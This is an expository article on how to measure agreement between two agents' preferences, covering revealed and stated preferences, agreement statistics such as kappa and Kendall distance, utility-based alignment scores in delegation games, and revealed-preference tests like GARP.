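# Measuring whether two agents' preferences agree when preferences cannot be observed

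## What it means for two preferences to agree

Preference agreement is the degree to which two agents order the same options in the same way. The agents may be two shoppers, a patient and the relative who must decide for her, a legislator and the constituents, two governments, or a person and an AI system acting for that person. Researchers in economics, psychology, politics, medicine and computer science have reasons to measure agreement, but they cannot observe preferences directly. They must infer each agent's preferences from what the agent says and does before they can compare them.

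### Orderings and numbers

A preference is a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective evaluation of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". Preferring X to Y is different from liking X. Someone can want neither of two things and still prefer one of them, as the sociologist Jeremy Freese points out in *Preferences and the Explanation of Social Behavior* (2008).

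A preference relation is an agent's whole ordering of a set of options from better to worse, with ties allowed. Theorists usually require it to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C.

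Real people's preferences can violate both completeness and transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. She has no ranking of that pair for anyone else to agree or disagree with, and an investigator who records her silence as a tie attributes to her an indifference she never expressed. Transitivity can fail when differences are too small to notice. Suppose 1,000 cups of coffee are lined up, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet she may clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

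When an ordering meets the two conditions, a utility function can represent it by assigning each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers for ties. In the chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman illustrates this with a character called Jill, who lists her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and ties on the same row. She then numbers the rows however she likes, as long as higher rows get higher numbers. Any such numbering is a utility function. The numbers only indicate the options' positions in the list and do not measure pleasure or anything else that Jill might have more or less of.

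So far only the order of the numbers matters. To get at how strongly an agent prefers one thing to another, theorists bring in gambles. They value a gamble at its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and they choose numbers that put the agent's gambles in the right order too. Take three people deciding about a holiday:

| | Beach | Lake | Home | Even chance of beach or home |
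|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Ben | 25 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| Carla | 10 | 7 | 0 | 5 |

Ana, Ben and Carla all rank the beach first, the lake second and home last. Ana and Ben would both rather toss a coin between the beach and home than settle for the lake. The toss averages 5 for Ana, compared with 4 for the lake, and 15 for Ben, compared with 13. Carla would rather have the lake. Ana and Ben have the same preference, even though Carla's numbers look more like Ana's than Ben's do.

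The reason is that each of Ben's numbers is twice Ana's, plus 5. In general, if *u* is a utility function and *v* = *a*·*u* + *b*, where *a* is positive, then the expected value of *v* for any gamble is *a* times the expected value of *u*, plus *b*. The two functions therefore rank all gambles the same way and express the same preference. (A negative *a* would reverse the ranking.) Similarly, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every reading by 1.8 and adds 32 without changing the temperature itself.

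Ben's 25 for the beach and Ana's 10 are therefore no evidence that he wants the beach more than she does, because their preferences don't fix a shared unit or zero point. Any sensible measure of agreement must give the same result after someone rescales one person's numbers in this way.

The options need to be specified as carefully as the numbers. Hausman has one preference between coffee and beer at seven in the morning with cereal and another on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn, but none between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer" as such. Two people who seem to disagree about coffee and beer may be thinking of different circumstances.

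### Preferences, beliefs and strategies

People with the same preferences can act differently because they hold different beliefs. For example, two people both hate getting wet, but only one carries an umbrella because she has heard a forecast of showers and the other has heard a forecast of sunshine. They rank the possible outcomes identically and differ only in what they believe about the weather. A false belief can even lead someone to choose the option she likes less. A diner who prefers soup to salad will order the salad if she wrongly thinks the soup has run out.

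Inferring a preference from a choice therefore requires an assumption about the chooser's beliefs. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* describes a man who has seen a coin come up heads six times in a row. He arranges to get blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, he arranges the opposite. If he commits the gambler's fallacy and thinks a run is due to end, he has chosen to get blueberries on the result he expects, so he prefers them. If he instead enjoys betting on changes in coin tosses, we can't infer from his choices which berry he prefers.

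An agent's choices can also depend on how it expects other agents to respond. In *Actors and Preferences in International Relations*, Jeffry Frieden (1999) distinguishes preferences, which rank the possible outcomes of an interaction, from strategies, which are the means an actor uses to get as close as it can to its top-ranked outcome. His example is a firm that wants protection from imports. It prefers a quota, which caps the quantity imported, to a tariff, which taxes imports, and it prefers either to no protection. The government prefers free trade but dislikes turning down a constituent. It will grant a request for a tariff but refuse one for a quota. Knowing this, the firm asks for a tariff and gets it.

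In this episode, the firm prefers quotas to tariffs and the government prefers free trade to tariffs, but an observer who took their behaviour at face value would conclude the opposite. The observer would also conclude that the two agree on tariffs, although a tariff is neither side's first choice. As Frieden argues, behaviour reflects both an actor's preferences and its response to its situation, and observation alone cannot separate them. The problem is just as serious for anyone who infers foreign-policy similarity from governments' votes and alliances.

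The firm wants a quota because it would raise earnings, so a preference in one analysis may be a strategy in a broader one. Two parties can want the same end but disagree about the means, or support the same means for different ends. A finding of agreement is therefore incomplete unless the investigator specifies whether the parties agree on ends or means.

Constraints also affect behaviour. Jill prefers bread to bananas, but she buys a banana because the shop has no bread or she cannot afford any. Two shoppers with identical preferences and different incomes will buy different things.

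### Stated and revealed preferences

Because preferences cannot be observed, researchers use a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for them. Two proxies are common. A stated preference is what an agent says it prefers, in a survey answer, a rating or a written instruction. A revealed preference is one that an investigator infers from what an agent chooses or does.

*Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008) notes that people can have preferences where they have no choice to make, such as between one season and another, or among the things they would do if they became emperor of Rome. Others can learn about these preferences only by asking. But Freese observes that people are often unsure what they want and are not always honest about it. In their introduction to *Strategic Choice and International Relations* (1999), which contains Frieden's chapter, Lake and Powell point out that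 people may have good reason to bluff when bargaining. For example, a government that would accept a compromise over territory may talk as if it never would, in the hope that the other side will concede more.

Choices are harder to fake than stated preferences because choosing usually means giving something up. But choices also depend on beliefs, strategy and constraints, so neither proxy is simply better. Two agents can agree by one and disagree by the other.

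Theorists disagree about whether a person's answer to a question about her preferences is a report based on privileged access to her own mind or just another piece of behaviour, the choice of a box to tick. Which reading is right depends on what a preference is.

### What a true preference is

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preferences in terms of choice and to drop all reference to mental states. Economists had already given up on utility as a quantity of pleasure, because they had no accurate way to measure it. Samuelson wanted to be rid of the psychology altogether. In the older models preference comes first and choice follows from it. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes the reversal: choice becomes the starting point, and the preference ordering is only a formal representation of it. (The economist Sydney Afriat later proved exactly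 when a shopper's purchases fit such an ordering.)

On this view, two agents' preferences agree exactly when they would make the same choice from every set of options, so agreement can in principle be observed. If one person gives to charity out of pity and another out of vanity, their preferences still agree as long as they would give the same way in every situation. Where no choice is possible, it is meaningless to ask whether preferences agree.

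Most economists never followed Samuelson that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the doctrine has been revived repeatedly. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) argues against its latest revival and names two standard objections, one from belief and one from causality. The first is that choices depend on what people believe as well as on what they want, as the umbrella carriers illustrate. The second is that preferences are supposed to explain choices. If a preference for vanilla is only a pattern of choosing vanilla, then "she chose it because she prefers it" explains nothing.

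The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. The encyclopedia illustrates his point with Erna, a dinner guest who politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the fruit basket, but would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. She fails the usual tests of consistency because an option she would not have chosen anyway changes her decision, yet she is consistent given the rule against taking the last piece of fruit. Comparing two agents raises the same problem. Erna and a guest who loathes apples will both leave the last one, so their matching choices don't show that their preferences agree. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen’s criticism of revealed preference theory and its ‘neo-samuelsonian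 critique’*, grants that the modern form of the theory escapes part of Sen's criticism, but finds that the criticism still has force outside consumer choice and markets.

In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) holds that preferences are subjective states that combine with beliefs to cause choices. Defenders of Samuelson's revealed-preference approach worried that claims about unobservable states could not be tested. Hausman replies that they confused a fair demand for testable theories with a ban on mentioning such states. If he is right, whether two agents' preferences agree is a fact about their minds that does not depend on measurement, and any measurement of it can be wrong.

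This view fits people better than governments or machines. Some of its adherents deny that institutions and machines have preferences at all, though they may appear to choose. Others take a middle position. Guala, for example, describes preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can arise from quite different inner workings. On that account, a person and a machine could share a preference even if nothing similar happens inside them.

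Psychologists have raised a different doubt, which is that a person may have no finished preference to find. Paul Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* that people often construct their preferences during elicitation, the procedure researchers use to draw them out, including the wording of the question and the answers allowed. The usual theory assumes that equivalent procedures yield the same ordering, but a woman might choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one she rejected. It is hard to say which answer gives her real preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic make the same claim about how often people construct preferences in a later book, also called *The Construction of Preference*. The claim allows for settled preferences too, such as many people's dislike of liver.

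If preferences are constructed, whether two agents agree depends on the procedure used to elicit their preferences. The same two people may agree when they choose between options and disagree when they put prices on them. A leading question could create agreement between people who had no settled view by pushing both towards the same answer. Comparing one person's choices with another's prices would be worse, since the difference might come entirely from the method. Freese goes further and holds that there is no "real" preference that could settle which procedure is correct, so researchers have to defend their procedure on other grounds.

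The dispute matters most in practice when the evidence conflicts. Suppose two people fill in a questionnaire identically and then choose differently. A strict follower of Samuelson would say that their preferences disagree and that the questionnaire is irrelevant. On Hausman's view, the next step is to find out what each person believed when choosing. If Slovic is right about the case, there may have been no single preference ordering to discover in either person.

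### Acting alike, knowing and getting along

Agreement is easy to confuse with other relations between two agents, such as acting alike. Two firms may both want only profit, but the one in a crowded market takes the going price while the one with few rivals plans around their reactions. Agents with different aims can also behave identically. In a strong version of the realist theory of world politics, as Frieden describes it, competition forces all states to pursue power, whatever they would otherwise want.

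Knowing what someone wants is also different from wanting the same thing. A nurse may know which treatment a patient would choose but want the opposite for herself. A couple may both want to stay at home but go to a party because each is convinced that the other wants to go.

Two people can have the same preferences and still come into conflict. Two flatmates who both love the crust of a loaf agree about which part is best to eat, but they will quarrel over it, while a flatmate who loves the crust and one who hates it can share a loaf peacefully. If the first two are asked to rank ways of dividing the loaf instead, they disagree, because each puts first the division that gives him the crust. Whether their preferences agree therefore depends on which options the investigator asks them to rank.

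## Formulas for the agreement between two known preferences

An investigator who knew both agents' preferences in full would still have to choose a formula for comparing them. Some formulas use only answers to yes-or-no questions, some use whole rankings, and some use the utilities that determine how an agent chooses between gambles. Two agents who agree perfectly under one formula can disagree under another that uses more detailed information.

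### Matching answers

Percentage agreement is the share of questions on which two agents give the same answer. Say Nina and Omar go through a list of 100 restaurants, and for each one they say whether they would rather eat there than at home:

| | Omar: yes | Omar: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina: yes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Nina: no | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They give the same answer for 40 restaurants they both like and 30 they both reject, so their percentage agreement is 70%.

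Some of those matches would happen even if their tastes had nothing to do with each other. Omar says yes 60% of the time. If his answers were unrelated to Nina's, he would say yes to about 30 of the 50 restaurants she likes and no to about 20 of the 50 she rejects, which makes 50 matches. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes this into account:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

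For Nina and Omar, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Two people who each say yes half the time and never match get −1.

Kappa depends heavily on how often each rater says yes. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare two tables that both show 85% agreement. Kappa is 0.70 when the two raters say yes about half the time, but 0.32 when they say yes 85% and 90% of the time. In another of their tables, both raters say yes 95% of the time and agree on 90% of cases, but kappa is −0.05 because two raters answering at random at those rates would agree on 90.5% of cases. Kappa can also be higher when the raters' rates differ more. At 60% agreement, it is 0.13 if one rater says yes 60% of the time and the other 70%, but 0.26 if the rates are 60% and 30%.

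Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another index, the B-statistic, which stays closer to percentage agreement in lopsided tables. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* describes a more basic criticism, that kappa's model of chance treats raters as if they were always guessing. Someone with settled tastes isn't guessing. If Nina and Omar both love nearly every restaurant in town, they have that in common, but kappa mostly removes this agreement as chance. Kappa is more useful for testing whether Nina's answers help predict which restaurants Omar likes, once we know how many he likes. Researchers who compare patients' treatment choices with their relatives' predictions report both percentage agreement and kappa, and it helps to see the full table as well.

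### Comparing rankings

Yes-or-no answers leave out most of an ordering, since Nina may also rank her 50 favourites against each other. The Kendall distance uses the whole ordering by counting the pairs of options that two agents rank in opposite ways. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* options, so the distance between two rankings of four restaurants ranges from 0 (identical) to 6 (reversed).

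Ties need an extra rule. If both agents are indifferent between two options, the pair adds nothing to the distance. If only one of them is indifferent, the pair adds a penalty *p*, which *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) sets at 0.5. If *p* is below 0.5, the formula is not a proper distance, because going from one ranking to another through a third can be shorter than going directly. For example, an agent who is indifferent among all the options is *p* per pair away from any ranking without ties. The distance from such a ranking to its exact reverse is therefore 2*p* per pair through her ranking, which is less than the direct distance of 1 per pair. According to *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019), Fagin and colleagues proved in 2006 that the formula is a proper distance for any *p* from 0.5 to 1.

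An assistant that chooses for a user may not need to be indifferent wherever the user is. For such cases, Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025) propose strict preference overlap in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*. A user has a strict preference on a pair if she is not indifferent between the two options, and the overlap is the share of these pairs that the assistant ranks the same way. In their example, a user who wants to stay dry likes an umbrella and a raincoat equally, a jacket less, and a laptop and keys equally but least. She has a strict preference on eight of the ten pairs.

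One assistant puts the umbrella and raincoat in a top class and everything else in a bottom class. It preserves six of the user's eight strict preferences, missing only that she prefers the jacket to the laptop and to the keys, so its overlap is 0.75. Another assistant ranks the raincoat first, then the umbrella, jacket, laptop and keys. It preserves all eight, so its overlap is 1, even though it would always pick the raincoat over the umbrella and the user is indifferent between them. With *p* at 0.5, both assistants have a Kendall distance of 1 from the user, because each wrongly ties or wrongly separates two pairs.

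Different systems can do best on the two scores. Karnysheva and colleagues tested several ways of extracting rankings from the 2023 language models GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. The language models ranked 40 objects for a car's voice assistant in 23 situations, such as driving to a park in the rain, and the researchers compared the results with the preferences of a model user. One method asked the language model about every pair of objects and gave an object one point for each win and half a point for each tie. Another treated objects as tied whenever the language model's answers about them formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

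With GPT-4, the points method preserved 85% of the user's strict preferences and the merging method only 14%. But the merging method had the smaller Kendall distance, 171 against 242, with slightly different prompts. It sorted the objects into about two groups, while the user had between three and four, and a wrong tie adds only half as much to the distance as a reversal. With Llama 2, the merging method put nearly everything into one group and preserved 1% of the user's strict preferences, but its distance of 177 was still lower than that of the points method with GPT-4. A system with hardly any preferences may therefore have a low Kendall distance.

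Neither score depends on where in the ranking a disagreement falls. Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, show why this can matter. In a ranking of five options, swapping the top two reverses one pair, and so does swapping the bottom two, so the Kendall distance is the same. But if an agent chooses the best option from each menu, swapping the top two changes its choice from all eight menus that contain both, while swapping the bottom two changes its choice only from the menu that contains just those two.

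Their alternative goes through every possible menu and counts the options that one agent would choose and the other would not. It gives 16 for the swap at the top and 2 for the swap at the bottom. In their example from the 2020 US presidential election, the Kendall distance can be the same for two voters who disagree about Trump and Biden as for two Trump supporters who disagree about the minor candidates, though only the first two would vote differently. An investigator using their measure can also give some options more weight than others. Kumar and Vassilvitskii's *Generalized Distances between Rankings* adds weights to the Kendall distance, so that moving an important item, or one near the top, counts for more.

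Closer agreement does not always make an assistant more useful. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who truly prefers route 1 to route 2 and route 2 to route 3, but one time in ten mistakes route 2 for the best. If a navigation app shares her ranking and shows her its top two routes, she picks the best one 90% of the time. If the app instead ranks route 3 above route 2, it shows her routes 1 and 3, and she always picks route 1. The second app serves her better even though its ranking is at a Kendall distance of 1 from hers, compared with 0 for the first.

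### Comparing utilities

Rankings omit the size of the gaps between options. In *Comparing Scores Intended for Ranking*, Bhamidipati and Pal define a version of the Kendall distance that also accounts for the spacing between scores. But the gaps in one agent's preferences can't be compared directly with those in another's, because their utilities have no shared unit.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, deal with this by putting both utility functions into a standard form before comparing them. In the version they use for their experiments, the calculation has three steps:

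1. Subtract the average of an agent's utilities from each of them, so that they sum to zero.
2. Divide by their length, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The new list has length one.
3. Find the distance between the two agents' lists, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Alignment is 1 minus half this distance.

Suppose Nina and Omar have narrowed their choice to four restaurants:

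| | Nina's utility | Nina, normalised | Omar's utility | Omar, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3 | 0.67 | 3 | 0.52 |
| Greek | 2 | 0.22 | 2.9 | 0.48 |
| Pizza | 1 | −0.22 | 0.1 | −0.48 |
| Burgers | 0 | −0.67 | 0 | −0.52 |

The two agents rank the restaurants identically, so their Kendall distance is 0 and their strict preference overlap is 1. But the distance between their normalised lists is about 0.43, so their alignment is about 0.79.

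The missing 0.21 reflects a difference in how they would choose. Suppose they can choose between a guaranteed table at the Greek restaurant and a gamble with an 80% chance of Thai and a 20% chance of burgers. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to each. Nina takes it because Greek food is worth only 2 to her, while Omar takes the Greek table, which is worth 2.9 to him.

Alignment is closely related to correlation. For two lists of length one that each sum to zero, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2*ρ*, where *ρ* is the ordinary correlation between the two agents' utilities. Therefore

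alignment = 1 − √((1 − *ρ*)/2)

Nina's and Omar's utilities have a correlation of about 0.91, and putting that into the formula gives 0.79 again.

If two agents' utilities are uncorrelated, the distance is √2, or about 1.41, and alignment is about 0.29 rather than 0.5, so a score of 0.29 doesn't indicate conflict. Nina would get this score with a friend who likes Thai and burgers equally and likes the other two less, but equally. An alignment of 0.5 requires a correlation of 0.5, unless one agent is indifferent among all the options. That agent's normalised utilities are then all zero, so the distance is 1 and alignment is exactly 0.5. By this measure, a friend who doesn't care where they eat is better aligned with Nina than one whose tastes are unrelated to hers.

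With ordinary length, alignment is 1 only when two agents have the same preferences over all gambles, and 0 only when their preferences are exactly opposite. This isn't true for every way of measuring length. If length means the largest entry in absolute value, the utilities (−1, 0, 1) are a distance of 2 from both their exact opposite, (1, 0, −1), and (1, 1, −1), which is not their opposite.

### Which options to count

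All of these scores depend on which options the investigator includes. Suppose she adds to the original list another 100 restaurants that Nina and Omar both reject. Their percentage agreement rises from 70% to 85% and their kappa from 0.40 to about 0.63, although their tastes haven't changed.

The same thing can happen with utilities. If the investigator adds food poisoning as a fifth option alongside the four restaurants, with a utility of −20 for both people, their alignment increases from 0.79 to 0.97, even though they still disagree about the Greek restaurant. If she compares only two options, alignment must be 1 or 0 unless someone is indifferent, because the measure can't distinguish mild preferences from strong ones.

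Weighting the options raises a similar problem. If each outcome is weighted by how often it occurs, the score depends on the correlation between the payoffs that the two agents actually receive. Sourbut and colleagues argue against this, because agents can also disagree about things that never happen. They recommend giving every outcome some weight, but that does not settle how much. EPIC and STARC, which compare reward functions (utility functions over the steps of a sequential task), also require a choice of weights, as does the S score that political scientists calculate from governments' votes and alliances. The best weights depend on the purpose of the comparison. If Omar is going to book tables for Nina, the restaurants that usually have tables free should count most.

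### Alignment in delegation games

Sourbut and colleagues developed their alignment measure to study delegation games, in which several people, called principals, each hand over their decisions to a machine, called an agent, and the machines interact. In their running example, two self-driving cars each carry a passenger and can take either the motorway or a scenic road along the beach. If both cars choose the same road, they slow each other down. The first passenger would like the beach road, but her car is built to favour the motorway.

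To keep the arithmetic simple, this version of the formula centres each utility function on the middle of its range and measures length by the largest entry. The first car's alignment with its passenger is then 1/3 and the second's is 5/6. Centring on the average and using Euclidean length would give about 0.24 and 0.90 for the same payoffs. The second car is better aligned under both versions, but values are comparable only when they are calculated with the same version.

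Alignment alone does not guarantee that passengers do well, since a car may share their preferences but be bad at satisfying them. The paper measures an agent's capability as the fraction of the attainable utility that it obtains, given what the other agents do. It also measures how similar the agents' preferences are and how well the agents cooperate. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and perfectly capable, but the principals still lose almost everything they could have gained because the agents do not cooperate.

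The main theorem limits the principals' regret, which here means the gap between the highest average utility they could have had and what they get. In outline:

regret ≤ (4*K*/*n*) × Σ *m*ᵢ(1 − alignmentᵢ) + *r* × (the agents' own regret) + *R*

Here *n* is the number of principals, and *m*ᵢ is the length of principal *i*'s centred utilities, which shows how much is at stake for her. *K* depends on how length is measured and can be set to 1 for ordinary length. The agents' own regret comes from their individual mistakes and their failures to cooperate, and *r* converts it into the principals' units.

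The alignment term can be derived as follows. For any gamble, Nina's and Omar's normalised utilities differ by at most 0.43, the distance between their lists. Suppose Omar chooses between two gambles for Nina and takes the one he prefers. In the worst case, his utility is 0.43 lower than hers for the gamble she prefers and 0.43 higher for the other, so she can lose at most 0.86 in normalised units. Multiplying by 2.24, the length of her centred utilities, gives a bound of about 1.9 on her original scale from 0 to 3. Typical losses can be much smaller than this bound, and Nina loses 0.4 when Omar takes the Greek table.

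The remainder *R* arises because normalising removes the scale of each agent's utilities. When machines maximise the sum of their own utilities, a machine whose utilities have a larger scale has more influence over the result, whether or not its principal has more at stake. So even perfectly aligned, capable and cooperative machines may not achieve the highest total utility for their principals. They will still reach an outcome that no principal can improve on without making another worse off. *R* is zero if the ratio of the principal's scale to the agent's scale is the same for every principal and their agent.

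In simulations with randomly generated games of about ten outcomes, the principals did better as each of the four measures increased. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attributed to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The bound was looser in larger games.

The researchers also tried to estimate the measures from samples, and found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. For alignment, they applied the formula to the outcomes in the sample. Measuring capability requires comparing what an agent achieved with what it could have achieved, and an investigator may never see those alternatives. Observing agents only as a group also doesn't show how well each would do alone. The researchers could estimate only upper limits on capability, and to do so they had to assume that no utilities were negative and that they could observe the agents both alone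 and together.

The experiment shows that a sample of outcomes can replace the full list when the utilities are known. They were known here because every observation in the samples included the payoffs to each agent and each principal. With real people and machines, getting those payoffs is the main difficulty in finding out whether a machine's preferences match its user's.

### Scoring a whole population

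Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, extend the comparison to populations of people and machines. They divide life into problem areas, such as grocery shopping, and assume that each agent has at most one goal in each. An area's basic misalignment score is the probability that two agents picked at random have incompatible goals. To account for goals that are only partly incompatible, they give every pair of goals a conflict value between 0 and 1.

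The overall score allows for how much the agents care. For each pair of agents, the conflict value is multiplied by the geometric mean of the weights they give to the area, which is the square root of the weights' product. Averaging over pairs gives the weighted score for an area, and averaging over areas gives the total. One of the paper's examples involves a customer, a shop and the shop's recommender system. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buys, the shop wants to clear its stock, and the recommender is designed to maximise the value of the basket:

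| Pair | Conflict | Weights | Conflict × geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and shop | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.32 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.9 | 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Shop and recommender | 0.3 | 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.25 |

The average for household goods is 0.42. For groceries, where the customer mainly wants convenience at a low price, the conflict values are all 0.1 and the score is 0.09. The total is 0.26. The total does not show that nearly all of the conflict is over household goods, so reporting the areas separately is useful here. Kierans and colleagues chose the goals, weights and conflict values themselves, so the example shows how the formula works and is not a measurement of any real shop.

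The highest possible misalignment score depends on the number of goals, *k*. For a large population, it is close to (*k* − 1)/*k*, or 0.5 for two goals and 0.75 for four. This occurs when the population splits evenly among completely incompatible goals and everyone gives the area full weight.

The total score also depends heavily on the list of problem areas, and adding minor areas can make a serious conflict look small. In the paper's second example, a self-driving car meets a pedestrian, and the areas are eight kinds of traffic incident. If the two conflict completely over how to avoid every incident, the paper's weights give a score of 0.70 for hitting the pedestrian. The total for one car and one pedestrian is only 0.21, because neither gives much weight to most of the other seven areas.

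The model also assumes that an agent with no goal in an area conflicts with nobody, that conflict is symmetric, and that every agent is equally likely to be picked. It does not represent power, so the customer counts as much as the shop that runs the recommender. It also gives no method for finding out what anyone's goals are. Multiplying the customer's weight of 0.6 by the shop's 0.7 assumes that both weights are amounts on a shared scale, but the agents' preferences alone cannot provide such a scale.

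## What choices can and cannot reveal about preferences

The formulas for agreement take both agents' preferences as given, but an investigator usually starts with a record of what each agent chose. The investigator can recover an agent's preferences from such a record only if they are identified, meaning that enough data of that kind would single out one preference among the candidates. A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't help distinguish between two preferences that would lead to exactly the same choices.

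### What a purchase reveals

Suppose plums cost €1 and figs cost €2, and Ann spends €10 on 2 plums and 4 figs. If she picked the best basket she could afford, she likes it at least as much as every other basket that cost €10 or less. Economists say her basket is "directly revealed preferred" to those baskets.

In symbols, let *p*ₜ be the prices on occasion *t* and *q*ₜ the quantities Ann buys, so that *p*ₜ·*q*ₜ is what she spends. Basket *q*ₜ is directly revealed preferred to basket *q*ₛ if

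*p*ₜ·*q*ₜ ≥ *p*ₜ·*q*ₛ

Choices can also reveal preferences through a chain of comparisons. If Ann bought one basket when she could afford a second, and bought the second when she could afford a third, then the first is revealed preferred to the third, even if she never had to choose between them.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, which the economist Hal Varian introduced in 1982, rules out contradictions among these comparisons:

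if *q*ₜ is revealed preferred to *q*ₛ, then *p*ₛ·*q*ₛ ≤ *p*ₛ·*q*ₜ

When Ann bought the less preferred basket, the preferred one must have cost at least as much. Otherwise she could have bought the preferred basket and had money left over.

Afriat's theorem connects this condition to utility. As Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, set it out, the following are equivalent for any finite list of purchases:

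1. Some non-satiated utility function explains every purchase. (Non-satiated means that a slightly different basket could always be better.)
2. Some continuous and concave utility function that rises with the quantity of each good explains every purchase.
3. The purchases satisfy GARP.
4. There are numbers *U*ₜ and positive numbers *λ*ₜ such that *U*ₜ − *U*ₛ ≤ *λ*ₛ(*p*ₛ·*q*ₜ − *p*ₛ·*q*ₛ) for every pair of purchases.

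In the last condition, *U*ₜ is the utility of a basket and *λ*ₜ is the utility of one more euro on that occasion. A computer can quickly check whether such numbers exist. The theorem needs non-satiation because a shopper who was indifferent among all baskets could buy anything without contradicting herself.

If Ann's purchases pass, some utility function fits them, and usually a great many do. Varian showed how to find the limits within which her preference must lie. For example, a basket of 7 plums and 2 figs would have cost her €11. She couldn't afford it, and it has more plums but fewer figs than the basket she bought, so she might like it more or like it less. We know only that she likes her own basket at least as much as anything costing €10 or less, and less than anything with more of both fruits. A wide range of baskets lies between those limits, and we can't tell from her purchase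 how she ranks them against her own. Purchases at other prices narrow the range, but it would close completely only if the investigator saw what she would buy at practically every combination of prices.

### Testing two people for a common preference

The same axiom, GARP, can test whether two people share a preference. The investigator combines their purchases into one list, as if one shopper had made them all, and checks whether the list satisfies the axiom.

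Say Bob shops at another market, where plums cost €2 and figs €1, and spends €10 on 4 plums and 2 figs. Neither he nor Ann can violate the axiom alone, since each has made only one purchase. But Ann could have bought Bob's basket at her prices for €8, and he could have bought hers at his prices for €8:

| | Cost of 2 plums, 4 figs | Cost of 4 plums, 2 figs |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's prices (1, 2) | €10 (bought) | €8 |
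| Bob's prices (2, 1) | €8 | €10 (bought) |

No single increasing utility function can explain both purchases. Ann could have bought Bob's basket and, with the €2 left over, another fig. She turned down those 4 plums and 3 figs, so a shared utility function must rank her basket at least as high as that one, and therefore strictly above Bob's. Bob could likewise have bought Ann's basket and an extra plum, so the same function must rank his basket strictly above hers. Afriat's inequalities lead to the same contradiction. They require *U*(Ann) − *U*(Bob) to be at most −2*λ*(Bob), and *U*(Bob) − *U*(Ann) to be at most −2*λ*(Ann). Adding the two gives zero on the left and a negative number on the right.

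The economist John Gross applied a test of this kind to an American household survey in 1995 and rejected the idea that everyone in it had the same utility function. That isn't surprising, because one person with unusual tastes is enough to make a large sample fail. Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, asked instead how many utility functions it would take to explain everyone's purchases, and found that four or five were enough for a survey data set of 500 observations.

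That number is a minimum and may be far below the true one. Castillo and Freer (2018), in *Revealed Differences*, point out that with one purchase per person, the method can't tell people who agree from people whose purchases don't bear on each other. Suppose Bob had only €4 to spend. He couldn't have afforded Ann's basket, so nothing he bought could contradict her purchase. Even if he spent it all on plums because he doesn't value figs at all, the two would still pass.

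Castillo and Freer used an experiment in which 1,182 Dutch adults each made 25 choices. In each choice, a participant divided a budget between two assets, each equally likely to be the one that paid out. Many participants' own choices were inconsistent, so testing whether a pair's pooled choices satisfied GARP would have been pointless. The researchers instead measured how inconsistent each set of choices was, and counted two people as "revealed different" if their pooled choices were more inconsistent than either person's alone.

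Their main measure, which comes from Afriat, is the smallest share of the budget that a shopper must be wasting for her choices to fit a single preference. Taken separately, Ann's and Bob's choices imply no waste, but a shared preference could explain both purchases only if at least one of them wasted 20% of the budget. If both preferred Bob's basket, for example, Ann wasted €2, because she spent €10 on her own basket when Bob's would have cost her €8. The figure for their pooled choices is 0.2 higher than either individual figure, so their preferences are revealed different.

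By this measure, the average Dutch participant differed from 695 of the other 1,181 participants. Sorting everyone so that no two people in the same group had revealed different preferences took at least 131 groups. When the researchers treated all 29,550 choices as if each came from a separate person and applied Crawford and Pendakur's method, 11 groups were enough. Observable traits barely helped predict who differed from whom. Adding sex, education and income explained hardly any more of the variation between pairs, although men varied more than women.

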